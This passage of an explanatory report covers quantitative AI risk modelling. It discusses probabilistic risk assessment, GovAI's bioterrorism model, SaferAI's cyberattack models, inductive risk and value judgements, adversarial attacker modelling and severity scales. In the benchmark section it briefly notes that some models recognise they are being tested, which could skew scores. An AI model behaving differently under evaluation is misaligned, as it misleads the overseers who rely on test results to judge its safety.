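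Engineers have drawn chains like these for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and branches forward, depending on whether each safety system works. In the general method, called probabilistic risk assessment, engineers put a probability on every branch, which lets them estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

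It does not transfer easily to AI. Engineers can break a power grid into generators and transformers and combine their failure rates, but, as Wisakanto and colleagues explain, a neural network has no such parts, and an AI system may find ways to fail that nobody drew in the diagram. Their adaptation traces pathways in both directions, forward from what the system can do and backward from the harm to society. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula that this adaptation uses for likelihood:

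P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands, such as 1% to 10%, because they doubt that anyone can justify a more exact figure. If all three terms fall in that band, their product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may accurately reflect what people know, but it is too wide for a decision that depends on a factor of ten. Assessors turn the estimate into a rating by choosing a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and combining it with the likelihood in a ten-level matrix. If they also recorded the number of deaths or the financial loss beside the level, people who disagree with the scale could still use the estimate.

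Some companies rate risks without setting out the steps that lead from a threat to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises NVIDIA's hazard score because the company doesn't explain how it arrives at its ratings for duration, detectability or frequency. The paper recommends breaking each threat into measurable steps and publishing them.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

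Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that benchmarks provide much less information about how likely anyone is to use that ability or how much damage would follow.

Cybench, for example, consists of 40 hacking exercises. A model's score on it omits the facts about users and targets mentioned earlier, and does not show whether criminals could already do the same thing without AI. The tasks also don't change as real attackers adapt. Workshop participants doubted the scores too, because some models recognise that they are in a test, some developers may tune their models to do well, and a benchmark that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them.

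Even an accurate score may measure skill at a step that has little effect on whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has two steps, with success rates of 90% and 5%, so that it works 4.5% of the time. An AI model that makes the first step certain raises the overall rate only to 5%. A model that raises the second step's success rate to 50% makes the attack ten times as likely to work. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives a similar example, in which moving through a large codebase could be the bottleneck that stops most attackers. Analysts can identify the bottleneck from a causal chain of the attack's steps, but not from a leaderboard.

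Links can also depend on each other. If an attack has five steps and each independently succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one underlying skill decides all five steps, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues expect AI abilities to be highly correlated in this way, yet most current risk models assume independence. Correcting this is laborious because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

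Better tests can fill some of the gaps. An uplift study measures one link in the chain fairly directly by comparing how well two groups of people perform a task, one with an AI system and one without. Researchers still need historical records or expert judgement to estimate the other links.

### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from a hypothetical uplift study and asks how many deaths its result would imply. The report comes from GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. It covers one narrow event, an epidemic that an individual or very small group causes deliberately with a virus, and it counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if at least 10,000 people die. The model multiplies six parameters:

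deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of that group who could also manage the practical side without being stopped. (Righetti's tables label O as the share who would be caught, but the calculation uses it as a success rate.) R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti makes separate estimates for three groups with different levels of training and combines them using Monte Carlo simulation.

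The report compares today's baseline with two future scenarios, neither of which includes new safeguards. In the first, AI coaches people through laboratory work and planning. In the second, it also helps discover new viruses. Brackets show 90% ranges.

| | Baseline | AI coaching | Coaching and virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People capable of making a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
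| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

With AI coaching, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, largely because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. An index based on the uplift study alone would not capture this difference or the way that ability and willingness multiply. When Righetti raises only the laboratory success of science graduates, to 10%, deaths stay below 10,000 a year, but they pass 100,000 when the share who try also rises to one in a million.

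That willingness is the hardest part to estimate. Past attempts to obtain such weapons suggest a rate of about 0.01 per million people per year, and a comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents suggests 0.1. Some of the people Righetti surveyed gave figures as high as 100. No test of an AI model could determine the rate, although Righetti thinks governments with access to secret intelligence might narrow the range.

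Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. For the AI coaching scenario, the experts' median was 7,000 deaths a year, half Righetti's figure, and their median for the baseline was 5,000. Some individuals' 90% ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so the agreement between the group medians and Righetti's numbers is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

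Righetti's model first reports harm only as deaths. Righetti then converts the 12,000 additional deaths into about $100 billion a year, using a value of $8.75 million per death from FEMA, the US emergency agency. The total would be $170 billion at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million. Finally, Righetti rates the results by placing them on the UK government's matrix of national risks and comparing them with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The deaths can be compared with that definition directly, so the rating doesn't depend on the dollar figure.

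Righetti calls the 2,000 and 14,000 deaths used in the conversion "expected deaths", but they appear to be medians of the simulated results. Righetti's central estimates for the baseline, a 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths, would give 3,750 expected deaths rather than 2,000. When a distribution has a long tail of very bad outcomes, the mean can be far above the median. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, a common assumption for such data, the ranges in the table imply means about four times as high as the medians. The added cost would then be over $400 billion a year instead of $100 billion, with no change in anybody's values. A published estimate should therefore give both the mean and the median, labelled as such.

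Values do enter earlier, through the choice of what to count. The headline results leave out illness, lost schooling and economic damage, and would not include an attack that killed 9,000 people. Righetti states these limits and publishes the model as an interactive tool, so readers can at least change the assumptions and see the effect.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has applied the same approach to hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable states conducting espionage. All nine use the same formula:

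annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split each attack into the steps it requires, using a public catalogue of hacking tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. They then estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They first estimate every factor as if attackers got no real help from AI, drawing mostly on crime statistics, case studies and reports by security companies. In a small test of this stage, described in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three.

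To account for AI, experts answer questions based on benchmark results. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had full access to an AI model that could solve a particular task but nothing harder. The benchmark score is then evidence about one step in the risk model, and the expert judges how strong that evidence is. This takes a lot of work. For one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range and a reason for each. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. They made their estimates alone, discussed them as a group and then revised them.

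To get results for all nine risk models, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when factors are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70% too low, their product is about 97% too low. In some cases, the human experts estimated increases in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

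The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves that person's overall view, so a run never combines an optimist's estimate of the number of attackers with a pessimist's estimate of the damage.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected annual loss. All four factors contributed, and none was the main cause throughout. The models gave a further increase for AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, a setting that is probably closer to the systems of late 2026. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the two models in which AI lowered the risk show why. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but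 part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges. For quantities, the researchers calculate a mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a low of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a high of 21, with a mean of 5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 2 but gives a range of 1 to 3, the mean drops to 2 and the risk seems to fall by 60%.

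The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not the losses that might occur in a particular year. An analyst could be fairly sure that the average is between $1 billion and $3 billion and still expect to see a $20 billion loss in an occasional year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk where rare attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

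SaferAI's researchers convert harm into money at the first step of their modelling, when they choose a unit. They note that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm, physical injury and death, but for simplicity they measure everything in dollars. This makes little difference for ransomware, where the loss is mostly financial. It matters more for the two models of sabotage against critical infrastructure, because deaths are never counted separately and so a reader can't apply a different value to them.

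The formula would work just as well with several units. Suppose ten groups each try to sabotage a water plant once every two years, and 4% of attempts succeed. That gives an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year. If each causes $50 million in losses, 30,000 person-days without water and an average of half a death, the expected annual harm is $10 million, 6,000 person-days and 0.1 deaths. Only the last factor, the harm per successful attack, needs a separate estimate for each unit, because the number of attacks and their chance of success are the same for every kind of harm.

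### Testing an estimate without a catastrophe

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues count this kind of checking among the least developed parts of the field. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources differ widely on the amount of damage, and the databases that track software flaws seldom record whether an attacker used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also find it harder to measure what attacks look like without it.

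Numbers still make some errors easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in losses and consistent yearly figures show no change, that is strong evidence against the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase could be reconciled with almost any result. An analyst can also vary each parameter to see which ones change the answer, or build several models on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most, which could be enough for someone choosing a safeguard.

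Adding up the risk from a few scenarios usually gives a lower bound on the total risk, because it leaves out the scenarios nobody modelled. A company that wants to show its system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound, which neither GovAI's single scenario nor SaferAI's nine can provide.

### Harms that are hard to count

Damage to democratic institutions has no obvious unit, and the method papers offer limited help in estimating it. Murray and colleagues intend their approach to cover harmful manipulation, but they don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up through long chains of effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Jackson and colleagues add that manipulation has no shared catalogue of steps like the one for hacking.

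An analyst can describe harm as observable changes. Suppose someone uses AI-generated phone calls to give 100,000 voters the wrong date for an election. If 30% listen to the call and 5% of those believe it and miss the vote, 1,500 people lose their vote. The analyst might give a range of 300 to 5,000, and could also estimate the chance that the lost votes exceed the winning margin. For a longer campaign, the analyst might estimate how many election officials resign after threats, what share of voters hold a specific false belief about the vote count, and how many local offices have no candidate.

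These indicators don't measure the worth of a democracy, and the analyst shouldn't try to assign one. Two people could accept the estimate of 1,500 lost votes and still disagree about whether those votes matter more in a close race, or whether losing them is worse than $10 million of fraud. Some indicators also need a judgement about which direction is bad. Falling trust in elections is a harm if the elections are fair but may be a reasonable response if they are not, so it makes sense to report trust alongside evidence of how accurate the count was.

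Indicators can also overlap. The 1,500 people who missed the vote are among the 30,000 who listened to the call, so adding the two groups would count them twice. If nobody can give even a rough range for a harm, it should stay on the list, marked "not estimated".

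## Checking the estimates for value judgements

Leaving the severity weights until last keeps them out of the estimates, but an analyst's values can still affect a probability. For example, whether an analyst counts a doubtful test result as a failure or a pass may depend on whether they worry more about missing a danger or raising a false alarm. Much of the work on values in AI risk concerns severity rather than probability. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* cites several studies that propose scales or dimensions for rating how badly a system interferes with people's rights, including *Quantifying Values: The Problem of AI Risk* (2026), by Sass, Novelli and Zio. Arguments about how values affect probabilities come mostly from the philosophy of science and from research on terrorism.

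### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements within science itself, as well as when they choose a topic or apply a result. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In Rudner's view, how much evidence a scientist needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis **inductive risk**.

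AI developers face the problem when they decide whether to flag a model as dangerous. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and clearing it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Suppose two reviewers agree that p is 20%, but one uses the 10% threshold and the other uses the 50% threshold. The first flags the model and the second clears it. They disagree about how bad a delayed product is compared with an attack, but a reader who saw only their verdicts would think they disagreed about the model.

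The rule follows from the standard method of choosing the action with the best expected result. Jeffrey (1956) used this method against Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor might want for children and a vet for pet monkeys. Suppose the chance of live virus is 0.5%. If the doctor considers using an infected batch 999 times as bad as wasting a good one, the doctor should reject any batch with a chance above 0.1%. If the vet considers it only 49 times as bad, the vet can use any batch with a chance up to 2%. No single verdict suits them both, and applying the doctor's standard to everybody would make the vet throw away usable vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability without accepting any hypothesis, and let each user decide.

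Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. Jeffrey also admitted that the view looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving the probability that they are true.

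Rudner's objection seems correct for risk scores, but less damaging than it sounds. An analyst who reports a p of about 20%, probably between 12% and 30%, has decided that this estimate is accurate enough to publish. But a reader with a threshold of 10% or 50% would make the same decision for any p in that range. Only a reader whose threshold is within the range, such as 25%, has reason to care how carefully the analyst worked.

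*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully, and uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its example. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the panel has to "translate" its claims. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele) also argues that advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

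This could happen with AI under Wisakanto and colleagues' method, which asks assessors for likelihoods in bands such as 1% to 10%. An assessor whose best estimate is exactly on a boundary has to choose the higher or lower band. The choice may depend on whether the assessor thinks it would be worse to miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. Publishing the estimate itself would avoid that choice, so Betz's advice is easier to follow in a numerical score than in a written summary for ministers.

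However, a range can be too wide to be useful. An analyst who says that p lies between 0.01% and 60% is very unlikely to be wrong, but doesn't help anyone with a threshold of 10%. How far to widen a range depends on whether it is worse to mislead people or to tell them nothing useful. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue more generally, in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. They were replying to Brian MacGillivray, who had defended value-free risk assessment. Philosophers still disagree about the value-free ideal. Sikorski, who defends it, writes that it was generally regarded as obsolete for about thirty years but has recently begun to win more support.

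### Choices made before there is a probability

In his reply, Jeffrey assumes that a scientist can report a probability and leave others to judge how bad an error would be. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that scientists risk errors much earlier, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. People who receive only the final number can't see those choices, so they can't apply their own judgement of how bad each error would be.

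Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of dioxin in rats by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. By 1990 they had a new classification system that was supposed to make the job clearer, but the seven pathologists on that year's review still disagreed and settled each case by majority vote.

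A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks unnecessary regulation, while one who calls them all harmless risks leaving people exposed. The paper industry had asked for the 1990 review, and Maine relaxed its rules afterwards. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because most of the borderline growths were in the two higher-dose groups, where the dioxin had caused other liver damage that was visible on the slides.

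Testers who grade AI models face the same difficulty. Suppose a model answers 500 dangerous questions, and 20 of the answers clearly give useful help while another 30 are borderline. The rate of harmful answers is 4% if the testers count the borderline ones as harmless and 10% if they count them as harmful. If they publish only one of those figures, a reader who worries more about missing harmful answers, or more about flagging harmless ones, than the testers did can't adjust it.

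The choice of mathematical model can matter even more. Kociba's team found no significant rise in tumours at the lowest dose. Some toxicologists took this as evidence that dioxin causes no cancer below some threshold. Critics replied that the study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a small effect. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would have half an extra case on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The same rate among a million people would mean 10,000 extra cases. A larger study would reduce both false positives and false negatives, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study with 200 rats. An AI analyst makes a similar choice by assuming that an AI model gives attackers no help until it passes a certain test.

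Even a test that finds no harm at all leaves a choice. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* contrasts a frequentist, who may give an event that has never occurred a probability of zero, with a Bayesian, who starts from a prior (a probability assigned before seeing the data) and so ends with a figure above zero. Other analysts use an upper or lower limit on purpose, to err on the side of caution or of light regulation. Suppose testers check 1,000 chatbot conversations and find no harm in any of them:

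| Method | Chance of harm per conversation | Implied harms in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian estimate, with every rate equally likely at the start | about 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | about 0.3% | about 30,000 |

The chatbot described earlier harmed someone in one conversation in a million, so a test of this size would almost always find no harm. The first method would then understate the harm, and the other two would greatly overstate it.

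An analyst who picks the upper limit because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm has put a value judgement into the hazard estimate. A reader who then applies a low threshold for the same reason counts the caution twice. Caution can also build up within an estimate. If an analyst multiplies three independent factors and uses the 95% upper limit for each, the chance that the true product is higher than the result is far below 5%, or about 0.2% if the factors are lognormal and equally uncertain.

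Jeffrey's reply can cover many of these choices if analysts publish the alternatives. The testers could report both 4% and 10%, and toxicologists could give results with and without a threshold. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* similarly recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. Douglas thinks scientists have to weigh the consequences of error themselves because users never see the choices. Publishing the alternatives lets users see them, which removes much of that reason.

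Publishing the alternatives doesn't remove all influence of values, because analysts can't publish alternatives they haven't thought of, and somebody has to decide when more testing is no longer worth the money. Still, values may have a small effect compared with ignorance. The borderline answers change the testers' estimate by a factor of 2.5, while in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, plausible figures for the share of capable people who would attempt an attack differed by a factor of 10,000. But a range that wide also gives an analyst room to choose a convenient figure, which is a reason to publish the whole range.

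Douglas holds that people can use their values to help decide how much evidence to demand, but that values are never evidence themselves, so people can't simply believe whatever suits their values. For example, a pathologist who sees a tumour because they want to see one has made an ordinary mistake.

### Attackers who choose their targets

A separate objection applies when somebody causes the harm on purpose. US agencies have used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the formula leaves out correlations among its parts. Attackers choose their targets partly for the damage they can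 do, so an analyst can't estimate each part independently of the others.

Suppose a successful attack would kill 100 people in a small city and 10,000 in a large one, for an average of 5,050. The average chance of a successful attack is 1% a year per city. Multiplying the averages gives 50.5 expected deaths per city. But if attackers are interested only in the large city, its chance is 2% and the small city's is zero, and the true average is 100 deaths. The general rule is:

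average of (T × C) = (average of T) × (average of C) + covariance of T and C

T is the chance of a successful attack, C is the number of deaths, and the covariance, here 49.5, measures how much the two rise and fall together. Another risk with 70 expected deaths per city and no such correlation would rank above this one if the analyst multiplied the averages of T and C, but below it on the correct calculation.

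Multiplication still works if C is the average damage at the targets that attackers choose, since 1% of 10,000 is 100. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks also rely on multiplication, so their damage figure needs to be based on the businesses that criminals pick, which may be richer than the average business. The figure will go out of date if criminals start picking different businesses.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an estimate can itself cause such a change. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, in case the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, so the ranking is wrong. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the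 defender thinks most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even a randomly generated one.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprotected target. The defender can protect one target well, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at either. The attacker cares only about success. Brown and Cox's figures imply the following expected deaths:

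| What the attacker can find out in advance | Protect B only | Protect both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can find out nothing chooses B, so it makes sense to protect B. An attacker who can check B in advance will switch to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail, and light protection for both then saves more lives. In the last row, the attacker prefers A if both would work and gives up if neither would. The chance that the attacker tries A is therefore 0%, 40% or 30%, depending on how much the attacker can find out, which the defender may not know.

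Brown and Cox recommend that the defender list the sets of probabilities that fit the known facts and choose the plan with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Here that means protecting both targets. Jeffrey criticised a related rule, minimax, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to maximise our losses. This criticism has less force when the opponent is a terrorist. But preferring the best worst case is still an attitude to uncertainty, and another official could reasonably protect B if the first row seemed far more likely than the others. The analyst can publish all the rows and leave that decision to the official.

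An attacker's wish to kill as many people as possible is a fact about the attacker, and an analyst can estimate it without sharing the wish, so including it in a risk estimate does not mix facts with values. In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) estimate how likely different threats are from the attacker's expected utilities, which are the values an attacker would place on the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The parts of the formula depend on each other because of what attackers do, and better models of attackers can represent this dependence.

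An analyst can test whether the defender's values have also entered the estimate by changing the severity weights, holding the defences fixed, and checking whether the estimated probability of an attack changes. If doubling the weight on financial losses raises the estimated probability of an attack on a bank, the analyst has probably substituted the defender's priorities for the attacker's.

The weights can still affect attacks through the defender's decisions. A government that starts to care more about deaths may move guards from banks to stadiums, and attackers may respond by robbing banks. The analyst can account for this by estimating the chance of each attack under each defence plan. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts an attacker's best response to every plan and then chooses among the plans.

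### One score, many probabilities

Some surveys ask people how concerned they are about a risk. If concern is probability times severity, a score of 10 could mean a 10% chance of a harm with a severity of 100 or a 1% chance of a harm with a severity of 1,000. Two people who both answer 10 would appear to agree, even if one thinks the evidence makes the harm ten times as likely and the other, because of different values, considers it ten times as bad.

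Observing people's choices also cannot separate their probability estimates from their values without a further assumption. Statisticians often infer a person's probabilities from the bets the person would accept, usually assuming that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, studied what follows if the prize's worth can depend on which outcome, or state, occurs.

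Let p(s) be the person's probability for state s, and let u(s, x) be the value to that person of receiving x in that state. Now take any other set of probabilities, q(s), that are all above zero, and define a new set of values:

v(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) / q(s)

For every state and prize, v times q equals u times p. A person with probabilities p and values u would therefore make the same choices as a person with probabilities q and values v, and an observer could not distinguish between them from any number of bets.

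Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrate the problem with currencies. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar next year will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. Maya is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in the first case and one that pays $1 in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think them equally likely. But the tickets pay 100 yen and 200 yen, so if a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, the same indifference means she must think the first case twice as likely as the second, with a probability of two thirds.

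AI catastrophes could change what money is worth, which affects how much people will pay for bets on them. Suppose someone is just willing to pay $1 for a contract that pays $100 if an AI disaster wrecks the economy within a year. If a dollar would be as useful to them after the disaster as before, the price implies a probability of 1%. If it would be only a tenth as useful, the price implies about 9%. Anyone who treats the price as a probability could therefore badly underestimate the risk. Paying forecasters for accuracy has the same weakness when one of the outcomes would make the payment worthless.

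The expected-harm formula avoided this difficulty by assuming the same weights in every outcome. Some people would reject that assumption. They might think, for example, that a death matters more when it is one of 10,000 in a single disaster, because a whole town is lost along with its residents. They can't use a published figure of 100 expected deaths, but they could use the probability of each possible death toll and apply a different weight to each.

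An analyst should therefore ask about probabilities and values separately. The first question might be how likely a defined event is over the next year, with no rating of how bad it would be. For the second, people would assume that the event has happened and say how it compares with some other harm. The *SciHazard* experts agreed more closely when they rated usability and novelty separately, which suggests that splitting a question can help in practice.

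Asking separate questions doesn't overturn the mathematical result, because that result applies to choices alone and the questions also rely on what people say. People may exaggerate a probability to draw attention to something they care about. An analyst can partly check for this by including questions whose answers will soon be known and comparing each person's forecasts with the results.

### Logs, distributions and second teams

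The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996), which criticised the Red Book's division, recommends that officials, scientists and the people affected deliberate together from the start of an assessment and again as the analysis proceeds. It distinguishes getting the science right from getting the right science. For the benefits office, an excellent estimate of the money lost to wrongful refusals would be the wrong science if claimants were mainly afraid of eviction. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) goes further and describes risk analysis in engineering as political.

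These are good reasons to let other people help define the event and choose which harms to count, but weaker reasons to distrust a particular probability once the event is defined. A critic who thinks values have distorted the probability should be able to name a judgement and show how much it changes the result.

Analysts can make that possible by keeping a log of their judgements. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements in an inquiry, and warned that otherwise they would make them unconsciously and haphazardly. Entries for some of the invented examples above, and for Brown and Cox's, might look like this:

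| Judgement | Choice | Alternative | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to count 30 borderline answers | Harmless | Harmful | Rate of harmful answers rises from 4% to 10% |
| How to treat 1,000 conversations without harm | Bayesian estimate | 95% upper limit | Chance of harm per conversation rises from 0.1% to 0.3% |
| What attackers can find out | Whether B would work | Nothing | Chance that they try A falls from 40% to 0% |

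The last column matters most because it shows readers which judgements are worth debating. Listing every rounding decision in the log would make those judgements hard to find, so an analyst could leave out anything that changes the result by less than a few per cent.

Analysts should also publish full distributions as well as best estimates. The threshold rule uses only the average value of p for a single decision about whether to flag a model, but the spread shows whether more testing might change that decision. With an average of 8% and a threshold of 10%, more testing is probably pointless if p is almost certainly between 7% and 9%, but it could be well worth doing if p might be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Brown and Cox make the same point about research on attackers, which has no value to a defender if it can't change what either side does.

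An assumption that everyone on a team shares won't show up in the team's log. Brunk, Haworth and Lee (1991) analysed one risk debate in *Value Assumptions in Risk Assessment* and concluded that opposing assessments reflected the dominant values of the people who made them. It therefore makes sense for a second team with different values to repeat the estimate from the same evidence. Suppose a team that worries most about missed dangers estimates p at 12%, and a team that worries most about needless restrictions estimates it at 4%. The teams exchange logs, and the first finds that its estimate falls to 5% if it adopts the second's rule for borderline answers. That rule accounts for seven of the eight percentage points between the estimates. The remaining point could be due to values, knowledge or chance, since two teams with similar values may also differ by a point.

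A developer can also test its graders. It could randomly assign half of them to grade a set of answers for a decision about releasing a model, and the other half to grade the same answers for a routine research dataset. If the first group consistently marks more or fewer of the borderline answers as harmful, the stakes of the decision are affecting the hazard estimate.

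## Reading the trade-offs inside a severity scale

Estimating every harm in natural units takes time, so assessors often ask experts to place harms on a **severity scale** instead. This is a list of levels, such as 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), each described by example harms called **anchors**. When the same level has anchors in both deaths and dollars, the scale implies an exchange rate between the two.

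*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, uses a scale like this to compare 24 risks from AI. It is a useful example because it includes the whole scale. It also reports the chance of the worst level separately from the average, so a reader can see what happens when the weights change.

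### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The 24 risks range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number who could rate each one varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

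For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over the five levels of harm to show how likely each level was in the next five years, so 30 points on "severe" meant a 30% chance. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The scale describes each level in ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

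Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on average. With pragmatic mitigations, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists in AI risk may be less accurate than practised forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. They also didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. Adding up the 24 figures would not give that chance, because the risks overlap and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

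Asking experts to assign points to each severity level avoids the ambiguity of asking how concerned they are. But they still have to decide which level a harm belongs to, and the scale's anchors largely determine that choice.

### What the anchors imply about a death

On this scale, a catastrophe is more than 1 million deaths or a financial loss of at least $100 billion. If the two thresholds are equally bad, one death is equivalent to $100,000. The same calculation gives different answers elsewhere on the scale:

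| Point on the scale | Physical harm | Financial loss | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of "substantial" | 99 casualties | $100 million | About $1 million per casualty |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million deaths | $10 billion | $10,000 per death |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 per death |

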